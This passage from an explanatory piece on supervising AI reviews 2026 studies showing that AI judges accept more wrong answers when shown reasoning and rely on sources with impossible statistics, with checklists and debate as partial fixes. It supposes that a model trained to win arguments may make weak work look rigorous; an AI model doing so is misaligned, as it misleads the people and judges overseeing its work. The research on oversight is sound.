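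But this works only where enough good examples exist, and the experiment tested short imitations rather than novels or original styles. The human passages came from the same group of writers who served as expert readers, although nobody judged their own work. These writers may also write better in their own voices than in someone else's.

Examples also don't solve the problem of supervision. If the model designs a system unlike any in its training, the company still needs some way to tell whether the design is good.

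### The appearance of sound method

A model trained to win arguments may learn to make weak work look rigorous, and AI judges seem vulnerable to this. In *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026), eight models judged answers to factual questions. Only 36% of the answers were correct. When the models saw the reasoning behind the answers, all eight accepted more of them and became less accurate. One model accepted 82% of the answers, up from 37%, and its accuracy fell from 72% to 50%. GPT-4o's accuracy fell only from 75% to 72%.

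Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, tested whether models notice when the numbers in an argument can't be right. They showed six models a workplace discussion in which four sources gave different estimates of a figure such as a company's customer retention rate. In some versions, one source described a sensible method but reported an impossible result. With 2,400 customers, it gave a range for the rate only 0.06 percentage points wide, more than 50 times too narrow.

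The models nearly always found the error when asked to review this claim by itself, but they often relied on the claim in the discussion. Adding impossible statistics to the description of the method increased the source's influence about 74% as much as adding valid ones did. Even when a model flagged the figures as suspicious, it usually still relied on the source.

The loss here comes from a weak judge. The error isn't tacit, because anyone who knows some statistics can state it and check for it. Pradhan and Goley gave the models a checklist of the exact errors to look for. They conclude that it made the models sceptical of good evidence as well as bad, although stated criteria should help with this kind of error.

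Their figures are more encouraging than that for some models. They measured a source's influence on a scale from 0, where the model follows the other sources, to 1, where it follows this one. With the checklist, the influence of impossible statistics on Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 0.67 to 0.28, while that of valid statistics fell from 0.68 to 0.50. For GPT-5.4, the influence of impossible statistics fell from 0.48 to 0.26, and that of valid ones only from 0.58 to 0.54. Both models became better at telling the two apart, although Opus also relied somewhat less on good evidence. The checklist increased the influence of both kinds on Qwen 32B and OLMo 3.1.

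In practice, nobody would know exactly which errors to put on the checklist. A debater could help by pointing out that the range is impossibly narrow and asking the judge to check it. Specific, testable claims like this helped judges catch faulty programs in the debate experiments.
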